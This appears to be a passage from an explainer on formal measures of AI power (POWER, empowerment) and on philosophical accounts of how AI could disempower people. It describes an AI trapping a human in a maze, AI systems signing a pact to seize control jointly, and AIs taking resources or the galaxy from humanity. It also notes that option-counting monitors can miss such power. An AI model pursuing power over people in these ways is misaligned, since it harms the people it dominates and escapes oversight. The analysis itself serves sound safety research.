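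The advantage showed up in POWER only because each state included both agents' positions, so some of the AI's possible goals depended on where the human was. If the states had included only the AI's own position, trapping the human would have added nothing to the AI's POWER. It could even have looked like a loss, because the AI has to stay at the exit to keep it blocked, which means giving up the rest of the maze.

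Harris's scores measure the ability to block the corridor and don't show the AI giving up options to do it. But suppose a robot bolted itself to the floor at the exit and left the human only three cells to move in. Each could reach 31 cells before, but now the robot could reach 1 and the human 3. The robot's empowerment would fall from 4.95 bits to 0, and the human's from 4.95 bits to 1.58. Comparing their options would suggest that the human was more powerful than the robot, even though the robot was holding the human prisoner.

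### Gaining power by giving up options

Negotiators sometimes limit their own options deliberately. Suppose an AI agent wants to buy a machine that is worth 100 to its owner's business, and the seller would accept 50 or more. The seller expects to split the difference at 75 and would reject a lower offer. The agent then permanently disables its ability to pay more than 55 and lets the seller verify this. The seller's best choice is now to accept 55, and the owner gains 45 instead of 25.

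Of the 51 whole-number prices from 50 to 100, the agent can now pay only six. Anyone monitoring the number of prices it could pay would record a large loss of power at the moment its bargaining position improved. (If the seller had made a similar commitment first, refusing to sell for less than 95, the same move might have left them with no deal at all.)

This is compatible with measures based on options, but it shows that we have to calculate them over several steps and include how other people would respond. Before the commitment, the agent could already get a price of 55 by committing. Its power came from being able to commit, and committing only reduced its options. A planner can also detect the change in the seller's options, because the seller could originally hold out for 75 and can now get no more than 55.

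Commitments can also combine the power of several agents. Bales imagines AI systems signing a binding contract to seize control together and use it to pursue all their goals. If seizing control were easy enough, which Bales notes is a strong assumption, this might be the easiest way to achieve even modest goals. Each system might have few options on its own, so measuring the systems one at a time would miss what they could do together.

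### When does an AI's power take power from people?

Bales warns against arguing that humans will lose power because AI systems will gain it and power always comes at somebody else's expense. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the argument uses "power" in two senses. Some power *over* people does come at somebody else's expense, but the argument for expecting AI systems to seek power concerns power *to* achieve things.

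To find better arguments, Bales distinguishes three ways in which people could lose power:

- *Domination*: AI systems have illegitimate power over people.
- *Incapacitation*: people can no longer get what they need to build a good life.
- *Disenfranchisement*: humanity no longer has a say in how civilisation develops.

Power over people doesn't always count as domination. A basketball coach who decides how the team trains has power over the players, but they agree to it and benefit from it. On some views, people can be dominated even if nobody ever uses the power against them. Scoring an AI system by its most harmful option fits those views, because the score doesn't depend on whether the system would choose that option. Bales mostly discusses power that AI systems actively use, and we also need to know the systems' goals to predict that use.

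AI systems might seek power over people to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. Bales points out that both reasons apply only within a limited range of abilities. A weak system couldn't take control, and a strong enough one might have little use for human workers and little to fear from human opponents. Even within that range, trade might serve the system better than force, since people could fight back with help from other AI systems. So an AI system's power over people won't necessarily keep rising with its abilities.

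An AI system can also reduce people's power without controlling them, by taking resources they need. This threat remains even if the system no longer needs human labour and human resistance no longer endangers it. It depends much more on how far-reaching the system's goals are. A system that has to recommend one share purchase in the next minute needs very little, but one that has to make as much money as possible, forever, could always use more.

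Thorstad notes that Turner and colleagues' theorem doesn't establish any of Bales's three kinds of disempowerment. An agent that most wants to be shut down pursues its goals by shutting itself down, and nobody else loses anything. An agent with a high POWER score might also use all its abilities to help people.

Measuring what people lose would detect incapacitation directly, but it could miss disenfranchisement. Bales describes a future in which humans keep Earth and still run a flourishing society, while AI systems control the rest of the galaxy and build a civilisation there. Everyone on Earth could have at least as many options as today, in which case a measure of lost options would show no harm. Bales counts this as a form of disenfranchisement, because humans would have almost no influence over civilisation as a whole, but leaves open how bad it would be.
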